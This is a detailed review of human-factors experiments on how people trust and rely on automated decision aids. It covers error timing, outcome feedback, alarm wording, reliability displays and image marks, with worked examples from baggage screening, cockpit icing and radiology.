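Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, provides the fullest test of the cycle. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, the aid named the cause, and the student either accepted its diagnosis or chose a different repair. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. The researchers knew which readings were needed to check the diagnosis for each fault, so they could measure how thoroughly each student checked. They had also warned the students that the aid was imperfect and told them to check its diagnoses.

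In the second of two experiments, 88 students worked in four groups of 22. The aid gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end of the session. For half the students, it had also been wrong about the first fault. The table shows how many students followed that final wrong diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses before the final error | No earlier error | One earlier error |
|---|---|---|
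| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 20% of the students who had never seen the aid fail followed its wrong diagnosis, compared with 5% of those who had. The number of correct diagnoses in a row before the error made no significant difference. Among students who had not seen an error before, more accepted the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones than after 20, the opposite of what would happen if they grew careless. But the groups were too small to rule out an effect of longer runs, and 20 diagnoses took only two hours, while a radiologist may use an aid for years.

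Students who saw no early error reported increasing trust in the aid over the first three half-hour blocks, until the final error lowered it to slightly below its starting level. An error at the beginning caused a sharp fall in trust that was still visible after five correct diagnoses. The researchers estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one failure. A second failure reduced trust again, but by less than the first.

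An early error affected students' checking less than it affected their trust, but the effect on checking lasted longer. Those who had seen one looked at 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the others, and this difference persisted after their trust had begun to recover. A trust questionnaire given late in the session would therefore have missed much of the error's effect.

In the first experiment, 56 students worked with a reliable aid for three 40-minute blocks. As they gained experience, they looked at fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, but they kept looking at about 94% of the essential ones. Much of the decline in checking was therefore a sensible saving of effort, at least while the aid was right.

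Of the 11 students in the second experiment who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six had skipped a reading they needed. The other five had opened every necessary reading, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow when the meter had shown a flow that was much too low. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Because it happens, records of clicks or eye movements cannot prove that someone has checked a case.

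### Early errors, late errors and easy errors

The timing of an error also seems to matter, though studies disagree about how. In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) had 208 people judge 14 legal cases before and after seeing an aid's advice. Trust fell after both early and late errors, then recovered quickly. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered. Kahr and colleagues suggest that people are more tolerant of an aid's errors if they have already seen it perform well.

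A 2025 student conference abstract published by the Berlin University Alliance reports the opposite result for trust, which was higher when the error came early, but reliance did not differ significantly. If participants completed the trust questionnaire at the end, those who saw an early error had more time to regain trust before answering. Researchers who measure trust only once can mistake a longer recovery for a smaller initial drop.

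An early period of poor performance can do more lasting damage to trust than a single error. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024), changed an aid's reliability over 300 trials of identifying the dominant colour in a display. When the aid declined from 100% to 50% reliable, trust started high and fell. Trust also fell when the aid improved from 50% to 100%, but it rose in a group whose aid improved from 70% to 100%. The researchers advise against letting people use an aid before it is reliable enough. This suggests that a hospital that introduces an aid too soon could lose much of the benefit of a later upgrade.

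This seems to conflict with the control-room result, where an early failure made people safer. The number of errors probably explains part of the difference. One wrong diagnosis prompted students to check an aid that was otherwise right, while Rittenberg and colleagues exposed people to many errors in succession. The effect also depends on which mistake users are likely to make, because an early failure helps people who would otherwise accept too much of an aid's advice but harms those who already use a good aid too little.

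Errors that look easy to avoid may be especially damaging to trust. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2006 paper by Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson, *Automation failures on tasks easily performed by operators undermine trust in automated aids*, whose title gives its main finding. A screener who sees an aid mistake a water bottle for a weapon may reasonably wonder what else it gets wrong. However, images that are hard for a person are not necessarily hard for an aid, so an obvious error on an easy bag may be a poor guide to its performance on difficult ones. In related work, Rittenberg and colleagues found that an aid's reliability influenced trust more when people were more confident in their own ability.

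People may also tolerate errors better when they can predict them. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved puzzles with a robot that failed three times. Their trust in the robot and their ratings of its intelligence fell less when it repeated one kind of failure than when it failed in different ways. A puzzle robot is very different from a radiology aid, but the same could be true of an aid that regularly mistakes one kind of harmless object for a threat, because its users can learn when to doubt it.

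Visible errors can affect trust more than visible successes, even when the errors do no harm. In a simulated course-advising service with 157 participants, a human adviser sometimes overlooked an invalid course (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026, *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*). The mistake reduced trust in the adviser even though every participant ended up with a valid timetable. An AI assistant that visibly corrected the mistake gained no significant trust.

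### Separating the display from the aid's record

Most of these studies varied the aid's record of right and wrong answers. To measure the effect of layout, researchers have to give everyone equally accurate advice and change how the interface presents it or what users can find out about it. To show how layout affects users' response to the first error, they also need a sequence of cases in which the aid makes one.

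Few experiments meet both conditions. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies of AI advice, only one of which deliberately introduced errors. In that study, by Klingbeil and colleagues, trust fell more than reliance did. The other studies mostly measured what people thought of an aid or whether they intended to use it, and neither shows whether they would catch its next mistake.

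The first control-room experiment comes close to the right design. All three versions of the aid gave the same diagnoses. One gave only the diagnosis, another also listed repair steps, and the third carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed the diagnosis. After 18 correct diagnoses, all three versions gave the same wrong one.

Students with the third version identified faults in an average of 21 seconds, compared with 28 or 29 for the other versions, although all the students had the same diagnosis to check. On the most complex faults, they also skipped more of the necessary checks. But they accepted the wrong diagnosis no more often, with five of 14 doing so, compared with six of 14 who saw only the diagnosis and seven of 14 who also saw the repair steps. In a control group without an aid, 13 of 14 students identified that fault correctly.

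Students therefore decided faster and checked hard cases less when accepting was easy, but their overreliance did not measurably increase. With 14 students per group, the experiment could have missed even a substantial difference in overreliance. The third version also automated more of the task than the others, so its effect can't be attributed to the confirmation button alone.

### Telling users whether the aid was right

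Better evidence supports outcome feedback, which tells users the correct answer after they have decided. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave students 30 difficult two-choice questions about science, logic and probability. The students then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers instructed the assistant to argue for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

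In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each discussion. The assistant changed 95% of students' minds on the fifth question if it had been right on the first four, and 61% if it had been wrong on all of them. In the second, 128 students received no feedback, and the assistant was about as persuasive after four wrong answers (89%) as after four right ones (90%).

The students had been unsure of their answers to these fifth questions. A third experiment, with 420 students, used a question that each student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Some students received a one-line recommendation instead of a conversation, and the researchers varied feedback and the assistant's record as before. The table shows the share of students who abandoned their correct answer.

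| What the student saw | Assistant right on the first four | Assistant wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line recommendation, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line recommendation, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Feedback made people less likely to be misled by a bad adviser, but more likely to be misled by a good one when it made its first error. Two-thirds of the students who had seen the assistant proved right four times then accepted its wrong advice over something they knew. An interface that displays a perfect recent record may have the same effect, although a longer record would include some errors.

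The two forms of advice recommended equally accurate answers, but across all conditions, 42% of students accepted the wrong answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after a single line. The conversation made the error more persuasive instead of exposing it. However, the assistant had been instructed to persuade, and a designer could use the same space to show evidence on both sides.

Among students without feedback in the second experiment, those with the consistently wrong assistant gave higher estimates of how often it had been wrong than those with the consistently right one. They were still just as likely to follow its advice.

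Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, tested the effect of feedback while giving every participant the same AI advice. In two experiments with 1,511 people in total, participants predicted whether couples from a speed-dating event would want to meet again, then revised each prediction after seeing the AI's. Some saw explanations of the AI's predictions, some learned the true outcome after each case, and some had both or neither.

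Feedback moved people's final predictions towards the AI's by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments, while explanations had smaller, inconsistent effects. Feedback clearly improved accuracy in only one experiment, by about 0.16 standard deviations. In the other, the improvement was about 0.05 standard deviations and could easily have been due to chance.

Part of the reason is that people overreacted to individual results. With feedback, the share of revisions that went past the AI's prediction rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. Participants who followed the AI and then learned that their own first guess had been better were more likely to go against the AI on later cases. The outcome of a single date is noisy, so even a very good prediction will sometimes look wrong afterwards. Showing the aid's record over a long series, such as the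 last 200 cases, might help people learn about the aid without reacting so strongly to its latest error, but Ahn and colleagues did not test this.

### Layouts that could hide or reveal errors

A layout can interrupt the cycle only by making people notice more errors or by changing how they react to the ones they notice. A large verdict in the centre of the screen could make errors harder to notice, because users see an answer before they look at anything else. Putting the source data on a separate page could have the same effect, because each check then requires a click and a wait. One-click acceptance makes it easy to skip the check. The control-room experiments included both separate source data and one-click acceptance, but varied only how much work followed acceptance. No experiment described here isolates the effect of a prominent verdict on how people respond to a first error.

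Keeping the source data beside the verdict should make a contradiction easier to see. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) provides some support for this. Participants accepted or rejected automated plans for uninhabited vehicles, each using both a less transparent display and a more transparent one. With the more transparent display, they judged more accurately whether to accept the advice, decided faster and reported a lower workload. However, greater transparency is a broader change than moving data into view, and people can still miss visible data, as the students who looked at it without taking it in did.

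Users may react less strongly to an error when they have more control over how they use the advice. *When Algorithms Err* (2023) reports experiments in which the timing of errors no longer significantly affected reliance when users had more control over how to use an algorithm's predictions. A radiologist who could use an aid's measurement while ignoring its diagnosis might be less inclined to abandon the aid after one wrong diagnosis.

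Feedback is the best supported of these features, but it is harder to supply in hospitals than at airports. Airports could use the projected threats that already test screeners to test the aid too. Hospitals usually order a biopsy only when somebody suspects disease, so radiologists who get feedback only from biopsies would learn about many of the aid's false alarms but few of the cancers that both they and the aid missed.

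### Interfaces that respond to changes in trust

*Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* studied people trying to detect deepfakes. Computational modelling indicated that their willingness to agree with an aid changed during the task with their expectations of its ability. If trust rises and falls during a shift, a fixed layout may suit the user only some of the time, and an interface could in principle respond to these changes.

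In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tracked trust over repeated decisions, with laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the aid's answer and its confidence, answered again, and then learned the correct answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. When the aid disagreed with them, doctors with high trust accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% at lower trust. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at higher trust.

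The researchers then adapted the interface to each participant's latest trust rating. When trust was below 5, the interface added an explanation supporting the aid's answer. This reduced underreliance at those moments by 13% to 31%, depending on the task and on whether the aid was overconfident. When trust was above 8, other participants saw reasons why the answer might be wrong, and overreliance fell by 10% to 23%. Showing the same material on every case was less effective, and supporting explanations on every case made diagnoses less accurate.

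On the science questions, a ten-second pause after the advice also reduced overreliance when trust was high. When trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not help. The supporting explanations came with a compulsory 15-second wait, which may have produced some of their benefit. The groups were small, with 30 laypeople or 20 doctors in each condition.

*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* tested a milder intervention. When some participants' trust was inappropriate, a message told them to take their time and check the display carefully, but it did not improve their decisions. Srinivasan and Thomason gave people something new to consider or made them wait, which may be more effective than asking them to be careful.

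High trust is not always a problem. If an aid is right far more often than its user, an interface that raises doubts whenever trust is high could lead the user to reject good advice. Some doubt was appropriate with Srinivasan and Thomason's aid, which was right about 71% of the time on average when its confidence matched its accuracy, while the doctors alone were right 74% of the time.

Such an interface would also need an estimate of how much the user trusts the aid. A screener cannot stop to give a rating after every bag, and a 15-second wait is longer than the screener usually spends on the whole image. Srinivasan and Thomason instead tried five methods of estimating trust from earlier decisions. The best estimates correlated at only 0.51 with people's ratings, and none of the methods reliably identified when trust was low or high.

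## What the advice should say in a fast repetitive task

A designer can word a baggage aid's warning in several ways. "Knife" describes the situation, "search this bag" recommends an action, and "80% likely to be a weapon" adds a measure of confidence. A screener can read any of these in about a second, so reading time is little reason to prefer one. The wordings differ in how much the screener still has to work out, and therefore in what happens when the aid is wrong.

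### Naming the situation or the action

A recommendation display shows the user which action to take, so the user does not have to work it out from the situation. But a user who wants to check a recommendation has to reason backwards, from the action to the situation that would justify it.

Crocoll and Coury (1990) compared displays that gave a recommendation with displays that gave status information in an aircraft identification task. People did about equally well with either when the aid was right, but did worse with the recommendation when it was wrong.

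Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people choose targets in a simulation of military command and control. One version of the aid organised the relevant information, and three others recommended choices in different ways. Correct advice made decisions faster. When the aid was more reliable overall, wrong advice reduced accuracy more as a recommendation than as information, but when the aid was less reliable, wrong advice reduced accuracy in both forms.

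*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) describes a flight simulator experiment on a task with higher stakes, handling ice on an aircraft. Ice on the wings or the tail can cause a stall, but the recoveries are nearly opposite. A pilot lowers the nose to recover from a wing stall and raises it to recover from a tail stall. Nine pilots had a status display, which showed where the ice was. Another nine had a recommendation display, which the researchers call a command display, showing what to do about the ice, and nine had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches, eight with wing ice, eight with tail ice and four with no ice.

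Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice. With inaccurate information, pilots with either display did worse than those with no aid, especially with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) report stall rates from the same study for both displays combined. Pilots stalled 30% of the time with no aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information.

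The aid in this study was right 70% of the time. If the stall rates of 18% with correct information and 89% with wrong information applied to every approach, the overall rate would be 0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89 ≈ 39%, worse than with no aid. The aid would need to be right about 83% of the time to match the stall rate without it. Pilots may have followed wrong information so readily because they had little to check it against. In a survey by the same project, 93% of 386 airline pilots said they detect ice mainly by looking for it, but a pilot cannot see the tail from the cockpit.

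Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be better in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues allow an exception for emergencies such as a stall, where responding immediately may be worth the risk of sometimes responding wrongly.

### How accurate the aid must be to justify a recommendation

The trade-off has a simple form. Let p be the share of cases on which the aid is right. Suppose that a recommendation improves the user's accuracy by g percentage points over a status display when the aid is right, and reduces it by c points when the aid is wrong. The recommendation gives better results overall if

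p × g > (1 − p) × c

If a recommendation gains 5 points on correct advice and loses 20 on wrong advice, the aid must be right more than 80% of the time for the recommendation to improve accuracy overall. In Crocoll and Coury's task, the gain from correct advice (g) was close to zero, so the recommendation had no accuracy benefit to offset its errors. It could still be worth having for its speed. The formula also gives all errors equal weight, although letting a weapon onto an aircraft is worse than a false alarm.

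In Rovira and colleagues' results, c changes as p rises. People who use a reliable aid seem less prepared for its errors, so each error does more damage, although there are fewer of them. A designer therefore can't measure c with a poor aid and assume the value applies to a better one.

The status display does not work best in every time-critical task. In Mastrianni and colleagues' experiment on treating injured children, only the recommendation display was clearly better than no aid. Its status display mostly collected findings the doctors were also hearing, so it added less than the icing display, which gave pilots information they could not see for themselves.

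The distinction matters less to a baggage screener than to a pilot because a screener has only two responses, and "danger" already implies one of them. The wording can still affect how easy the advice is to check, since "knife" gives the screener a shape to look for and "danger" does not. None of these experiments tested that difference on X-ray images.

### Two messages or four

An aid that reports "danger" or "safe" usually computes a graded score and then applies a cutoff. In baggage screening, a bag that scores just above the cutoff gets the same "danger" message as one containing an unmistakable gun. A likelihood alarm has more cutoffs, so its messages preserve more of the information in the score. In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) review earlier studies of such alarms and conclude that people generally trust and follow an alert more when it indicates a higher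 likelihood.

The case for likelihood alarms looks strongest when targets are rare. Suppose 20 bags in 1,000 contain a threat, and a binary aid catches 90% of threats and raises false alarms on 10% of harmless bags. It would flag 18 threats and 98 harmless bags, so only 16% of its alarms would be right. If the same aid could divide its alarms into two grades, as Zhou's subway aid did, about 58 bags would get the stronger alarm, and 16 of those would contain threats. The other 58 would get the weaker alarm, and only two would contain threats. A screener could then give most attention to the bags with the stronger alarm.

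However, people do not necessarily use the extra grades well. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) did find that people performed better with a graded alarm, which had the message "potentially too high" between "ok" and "too high", than with a binary one. But their participants had a second task to do at the same time, and screeners usually don't.

### The subway screening experiment

Zhou tested binary and likelihood alarms on X-ray images of bags. Eighteen graduate students at Tsinghua University in Beijing took part, in three groups of six. The aid was right on 70% of images for one group, 80% for another and 90% for the third, and the students knew their aid's accuracy. Each student screened 100 images with each of three alarm types, in an order that varied between students, and had nine seconds per image. Thirty images in each hundred contained a knife, a gun, scissors or a cutter.

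The binary alarm showed either "Danger" or "Safe". The likelihood alarm added "Warning", for a possible item detected with lower confidence, and "Possible safe", for a bag in which the aid had found no item but could not rule one out. The third type, called automated decision, was the binary alarm with the "Safe" images hidden.

For each message, the table shows how often the image contained a forbidden item, calculated from Zhou's settings. The number in brackets is how many images per hundred got that message.

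| Message | 70% reliable aid | 80% reliable aid | 90% reliable aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary: "Danger" | 50% (42) | 63% (38) | 79% (34) |
| Binary: "Safe" | 16% (58) | 10% (62) | 5% (66) |
| Likelihood: "Danger" | 69% (13) | 77% (22) | 89% (27) |
| Likelihood: "Warning" | 41% (29) | 44% (16) | 43% (7) |
| Likelihood: "Possible safe" | 20% (35) | 20% (20) | 22% (9) |
| Likelihood: "Safe" | 9% (23) | 5% (42) | 2% (57) |

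The message wording did not match these figures well. The instructions described every "Danger" message as confident, but with the binary alarm at 70% reliability, the message was right only half the time. Most bags marked "Warning" were harmless at every reliability level, although the word sounds like a milder "Danger". A student who could not judge a bag should have answered yes to "Danger" and no to "Warning".

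With the binary alarm, students' sensitivity rose with the aid's reliability. Zhou reports that it was about 70%, 41% and 11% higher than the sensitivity of the aid alone, which gives a d′ of roughly 1.8, 2.4 and 2.8. With the likelihood alarm, sensitivity was highest at 80% reliability. At 90% it averaged 1.87, well below the 2.56 that the aid alone would have scored. The difference between the two alarms was statistically significant only at 90% reliability (p = .003).

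Zhou concludes that designers should use a likelihood alarm with a less reliable aid and a binary alarm with a more reliable one. The proposed reason is that the likelihood alarm's intermediate messages add useful information when the aid is often wrong, but mostly cause confusion when people could simply follow it.

The information in the messages doesn't support this rule. Zhou estimates that most of the students had a d′ of about 2 without help. Suppose a person with that ability used the messages perfectly and made errors independent of the aid's. At 70% reliability, they would answer 87.8% of images correctly with the binary alarm and 88.3% with the likelihood alarm. At 90% reliability, they would answer 93.7% and 94.9% correctly. The extra messages are therefore slightly more useful with the better aid, but the possible gain is small in both cases.

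The poor result at 90% must then have come from how the students used the messages. With a neutral cutoff, a d′ of 2.8 means about 92% correct, and a d′ of 1.87 means about 83%. That is nine extra errors per hundred images, but the two alarms gave different messages on only 16. Either the students got most of those 16 wrong, or the additional messages also disturbed their decisions about the other images. If confusion was the problem, clearer wording or more than ten practice images might have reduced it.

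### What six people per group can show

Each student used both alarms, so differences in ability can't explain the gap at 90% reliability, and the p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation. But six students are too few to give a good estimate of how large the effect would be for other people, because one or two who misunderstood the messages could have produced much of the gap.

The results at 70% and 80% reliability are even less informative. The alarms didn't differ significantly, but that doesn't show they work equally well, because an experiment with so few students could easily have missed a real difference. Without a significant difference, the performance data also don't support the recommendation to use likelihood alarms with less reliable aids. Sensitivity with the likelihood alarm didn't vary significantly with reliability either (p = .23), so the apparent drop between 80% and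 90% may reflect differences between the groups.

Zhou recruited 21 students and excluded one for being less accurate than the aid. This is risky because the study's main finding is that the average score was below the aid's, so the exclusion rule could remove the behaviour the study set out to measure. The paper gives no reason for the loss of two other students.

The students also had no session without an aid, so the 70% improvement with the least reliable aid is relative to the aid's performance alone, not the students' unaided performance. If Zhou's estimate of the students' unaided ability is right, those with the binary alarm at 70% reliability (a d′ of about 1.8) may have done slightly worse than they would have alone.

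The students also rated each alarm type on five aspects of trust. At 70% reliability, they gave the likelihood alarm the highest ratings for competence, faith and perceived reliability. The binary alarm was rated highest on all five aspects at 80%, as was the automated decision at 90%. Only one of the 15 comparisons was statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. The interviews followed a similar pattern. Students with the 70% aid wanted more information even if it slowed them down, and felt they had to check every "Safe" image. Those with the 90% aid were willing to follow its advice.

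### Hiding the images that the aid calls safe

The automated decision version saves the most work. With the 90% aid, a student had to inspect 34 images instead of 100, but three of the 30 forbidden items never appeared on the screen. With the 70% aid, nine never appeared. The team's hit rate can't exceed the aid's, however skilled the screener is.

Zhou left this version out of the analysis of sensitivity because the students made no decision about the hidden images. The experiment therefore shows that students liked the arrangement when the aid was good, but it does not show how well they screened with it.

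If a binary alarm leaves every image visible, the screener can still find threats the aid missed. A screener with a d′ of 2 who used the 90% aid's messages to maximize correct answers would still find about 30% of the threats in bags marked "Safe", or about one of the three. Hiding the images of "Safe" bags would remove a larger share of the images at a real checkpoint, where threats are much rarer. With 20 threats in 1,000 bags and the same error rates, the screener would see 116 images instead of 1,000 and miss the two threats in the hidden images.

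Hiding images also removes evidence of such errors. Students in the 90% group said their confidence in the automated decision version grew as they saw it perform consistently, but they could see only its alarms. An airport using this layout would need another way to find misses, such as sending a random sample of hidden images to a second screener.

### Which reliability figure to show

A designer can describe an aid's reliability with several different figures, which people easily confuse. Du and colleagues give the example of an airport aid that detects 95% of threats and clears 95% of harmless bags, when 1% of bags contain a threat. Among 10,000 bags, the aid flags 95 of the 100 threats and 495 of the 9,900 harmless bags. The chance that a flagged bag contains a threat is therefore 95/590, or 16%. A screener who knows only that the aid is "95% accurate" may think the chance is 95%.

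The 16% is the positive predictive value, the chance that an alarm is right. The negative predictive value is the chance that a bag without an alarm is harmless. A person needs these figures when a message appears. People given only hit and correct-rejection rates have to estimate the prevalence and calculate the predictive values themselves.

Du and colleagues tested whether it makes a practical difference which accuracy figure people see. Sixty students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while looking for a person in four drone photographs. They could see only one task at a time, and each trial lasted ten seconds. A detector played the word "Danger" when it detected someone and was silent otherwise. Every student used two detectors, one right 74% of the time and the other 90%. Throughout, the screen showed one group the detectors' overall accuracy, another their predictive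 values, and a third their hit and correct-rejection rates.

The table shows how often students accepted the detector's silence without looking at the photographs, and their average score per trial out of 15.

| Figures shown | Accepted silence, weaker detector | Accepted silence, stronger detector | Score, weaker detector | Score, stronger detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 47% | 80% | 10.58 | 12.15 |
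| Predictive values | 84% | 91% | 10.97 | 12.22 |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 38% | 60% | 9.93 | 11.38 |

Students who knew the predictive values accepted the detector's silence most often, which was sensible because silence was correct 92% of the time with the weaker detector and 97% with the stronger one. Students who knew the hit and correct-rejection rates scored lowest. Students who knew the overall accuracy scored almost as well as those who knew the predictive values, even though overall accuracy is a single figure for both alarms and silence.

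The gain came from the joystick task. The three groups detected people about equally well, but those who checked the photographs less had more time for tracking. The type of figure did not significantly affect how often students accepted an alarm without checking or how much they trusted the detector.

Matching the acceptance rate to the predictive value, which Du and colleagues treat as ideal, does not earn the most points. Under their rule, a user should accept 97% of silences if 97% are right. But with the stronger detector, checking after a silence could gain at most five points on 3% of trials, or 0.15 points on average, and it took time from tracking. A student who expected to lose more than 0.15 points in tracking per check should never have checked after a silence.

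If 20 of 1,000 bags contained threats, and an aid were right on 90% of threats and 90% of harmless bags, its "Safe" messages would be right 99.8% of the time. That figure is accurate and is what the screener wants to know, but a screener who saw it beside every cleared bag might stop looking, even though those bags would include 2 of the 20 threats. Showing a predictive value only on alarms would avoid this problem, although Du and colleagues did not test such a display.

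### Where to put the reliability information

Even the right figure is of little use if people don't connect it with the advice. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) studied this in a combat identification task, where people had to tell friendly soldiers from enemies. Their aid identified some soldiers as friendly and was always right when it did. It labelled the rest "unknown", and these could be friendly, hostile or neutral. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) had earlier found that people relied on such an aid more appropriately when they knew what share of its "unknown" responses were hostile.

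Neyedli and colleagues tested four displays of this kind of information. Each was either integrated with the aid's identification or separate from it, and either a pie chart or a random mesh, a pattern in which the mixture of colours showed the proportions. According to Du and colleagues' review, people relied on the aid more appropriately, and were better at telling friend from foe, with the integrated displays and with the mesh.

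Wickens and Carswell's proximity compatibility principle predicts the benefit of integration, because the user has to combine the identification with its reliability to reach a decision. But integration isn't always enough. Fletcher, Bartlett and colleagues (2017) put rings on a simulated sonar display to show how likely each return was to be a target, and the rings did not seem to improve people's ability to tell targets from noise.

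Bartlett and McCarley found that showing an aid's certainty did not improve people's use of the aid in their orange and blue dot task, whichever format they tried. In the 2017 experiments, the aid gave a number for the strength of its evidence. In a 2019 follow-up, it gave odds, such as 39 to 1, or a percentage.

Moving a figure and changing its notation may address different problems. Moving it next to the advice helps someone who would otherwise overlook it or fail to connect the two. Changing a percentage into odds doesn't help someone who has read the figure but gives it too little weight, as Bartlett and McCarley's participants did. This distinction does not explain why Neyedli and colleagues also found an advantage for the mesh over the pie chart, since those differ in form. A mesh may give people an impression of uncertainty without their having to read a chart, but that is a guess.

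### Why a confidence label may change behaviour but not results

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tested confidence labels together with a fuller display of an aid's reasoning. 131 students assigned uninhabited vehicles to 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds for each. The aid recommended one of two vehicles and was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw a label describing the aid as "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant it was right 90% or 60% of the time. Every student used a basic display for half the missions and a more transparent one for the other half. The transparent display showed which factors the aid had taken into account and how it had scored each vehicle, so a user could see, for example, if it had ignored rain on a vehicle's route.

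The transparent display improved the students' sensitivity by about a third of a standard deviation. They also made decisions faster and reported a lower workload. But sensitivity improved because they accepted correct advice more often. They were no better at rejecting wrong advice, even though the display contained the evidence of the aid's mistake.

The confidence labels had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust, although the students did respond to them. They took longer and rejected more advice, both right and wrong, when the aid was only "somewhat" confident, and accepted more of both when it was "highly" confident. These effects roughly cancelled out, and the transparent display did not help students use the labels better.

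Part of the explanation is that the labels rarely changed what the student should do. Someone with no opinion of their own should accept the advice whether it is 90% or 60% likely to be right, so they would be right on 75% of missions with or without the labels. The labels help only someone who also has some independent judgement. A person with a d′ of 1.5 who used them perfectly would be right on about 84.6% of missions, compared with 82.5% without them, and a gain that small would be easy to miss even if everyone achieved it.

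*Supporting trust calibration* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) found a clear benefit from showing an aid's confidence, in a task where the confidence level changed what people should do. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in an icing simulator. Half of them knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the others saw its current confidence. Those who saw its confidence had significantly fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working. The aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high, but only 25% when it was low. If there were two possible responses and confidence was low half the time, a pilot who always followed the aid would be right on 57% of approaches, and one who did the opposite whenever confidence was low would be right on 82%. Many of the pilots rejected all low-confidence advice, which is a good rule with such an aid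 but would be a mistake with one that was still right 60% of the time when its confidence was low.

A second task may also matter. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* points out that the studies in which graded alarms helped also gave people something else to do at the same time. A confidence label can then show which advice is worth the time to check, even if it does not make the check more accurate. Du and colleagues' students benefited in this way, through better tracking rather than better detection. The dot and vehicle experiments had no second task, so they could not have shown this benefit.

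A screener's competing task is the next bag in the queue. If this explanation is right, a likelihood alarm would be more likely to shorten the queue than to catch more weapons. Zhou's students tended to clear harmless bags faster with the likelihood alarm than with the binary one, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .063).

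## How marks on an image direct the search

A warning such as "knife" leaves the screener to find the knife. A mark on the image also shows where to look. This saves time when the mark is right, but it can draw attention away from a target elsewhere. How much a mark helps depends on why the person would have missed the target without it.

### Three ways to miss a target

People see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, so they inspect an image in brief pauses, called fixations, with quick jumps between them. In their early eye-tracking study of lung nodules, Kundel and Nodine counted a radiologist as having looked at a nodule if the radiologist's gaze came within 2.8° of it, about 3 cm on a screen 60 cm away. They called a miss a search error if the radiologist never looked at the nodule (30% of misses), a recognition error if the radiologist only glanced at it (25%), and a decision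 error if the radiologist looked for longer (45%). As Brunyé and colleagues explain, Kundel and Nodine took a glance to mean that the nodule had not stood out from the surrounding tissue, and a longer look to mean that the radiologist had noticed it but misjudged it.

A box may prevent recognition errors as well as search errors, because people probably look longer at a place where they expect to find something. If boxes only guided the eyes, even perfect ones could have prevented at most 55% of these misses. But a box also marks the place as suspicious, which can change the radiologist's decision. Because the box gives no evidence, it also pushes the radiologist toward judging a harmless place as suspicious.

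In *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search*, Deza, Surana and Eckstein compared types of error with and without an aid. Their 120 participants searched outdoor scenes for people carrying weapons. The aid drew red boxes around people it classed as armed and blue boxes around those it classed as unarmed. The boxes reduced false alarms but had no significant effect on how often participants failed to look at a target. Among participants who found fewer targets than the aid did, the boxes may have reduced how many targets they looked at but still missed (p = .058). One would expect marks that mainly guide the eyes to do the opposite, reducing failures to look at targets rather than failures to recognize them. The likely reason is that armed and unarmed people both had boxes, which gave less guidance than a few marks on suspicious places would.

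A mark can also affect how people search the rest of the image. Radiologists have long worried about "satisfaction of search", in which someone who has found one abnormality stops too early and misses another. Brunyé and colleagues describe later work by Berbaum and colleagues in which finding one lung nodule did not stop people from detecting others but changed their willingness to report them. A box that leads a radiologist to one finding might have a similar effect.

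Experts may not need a mark to start their search. According to a later model by Kundel and colleagues, an expert often senses a cancer in the first glance at a mammogram and then looks for it. Novices are more easily distracted by whatever stands out. In one study, novice pathologists returned to conspicuous but irrelevant regions nearly three times as often as experts. A bright box around a harmless shadow can distract a novice in the same way.

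### Boxes and graded marks

Many aids draw an identical box, circle or arrow wherever their score passes a cutoff, so the mark, like a binary alarm, doesn't show how far the score passed it. Soft highlighting instead varies the strength of each mark with the aid's confidence. A likelihood alarm shows degrees of confidence for a whole image, but graded marks also show the user which places to inspect first. They can look like the heatmaps that some aids use to explain a verdict, but those show which parts of the image influenced it.

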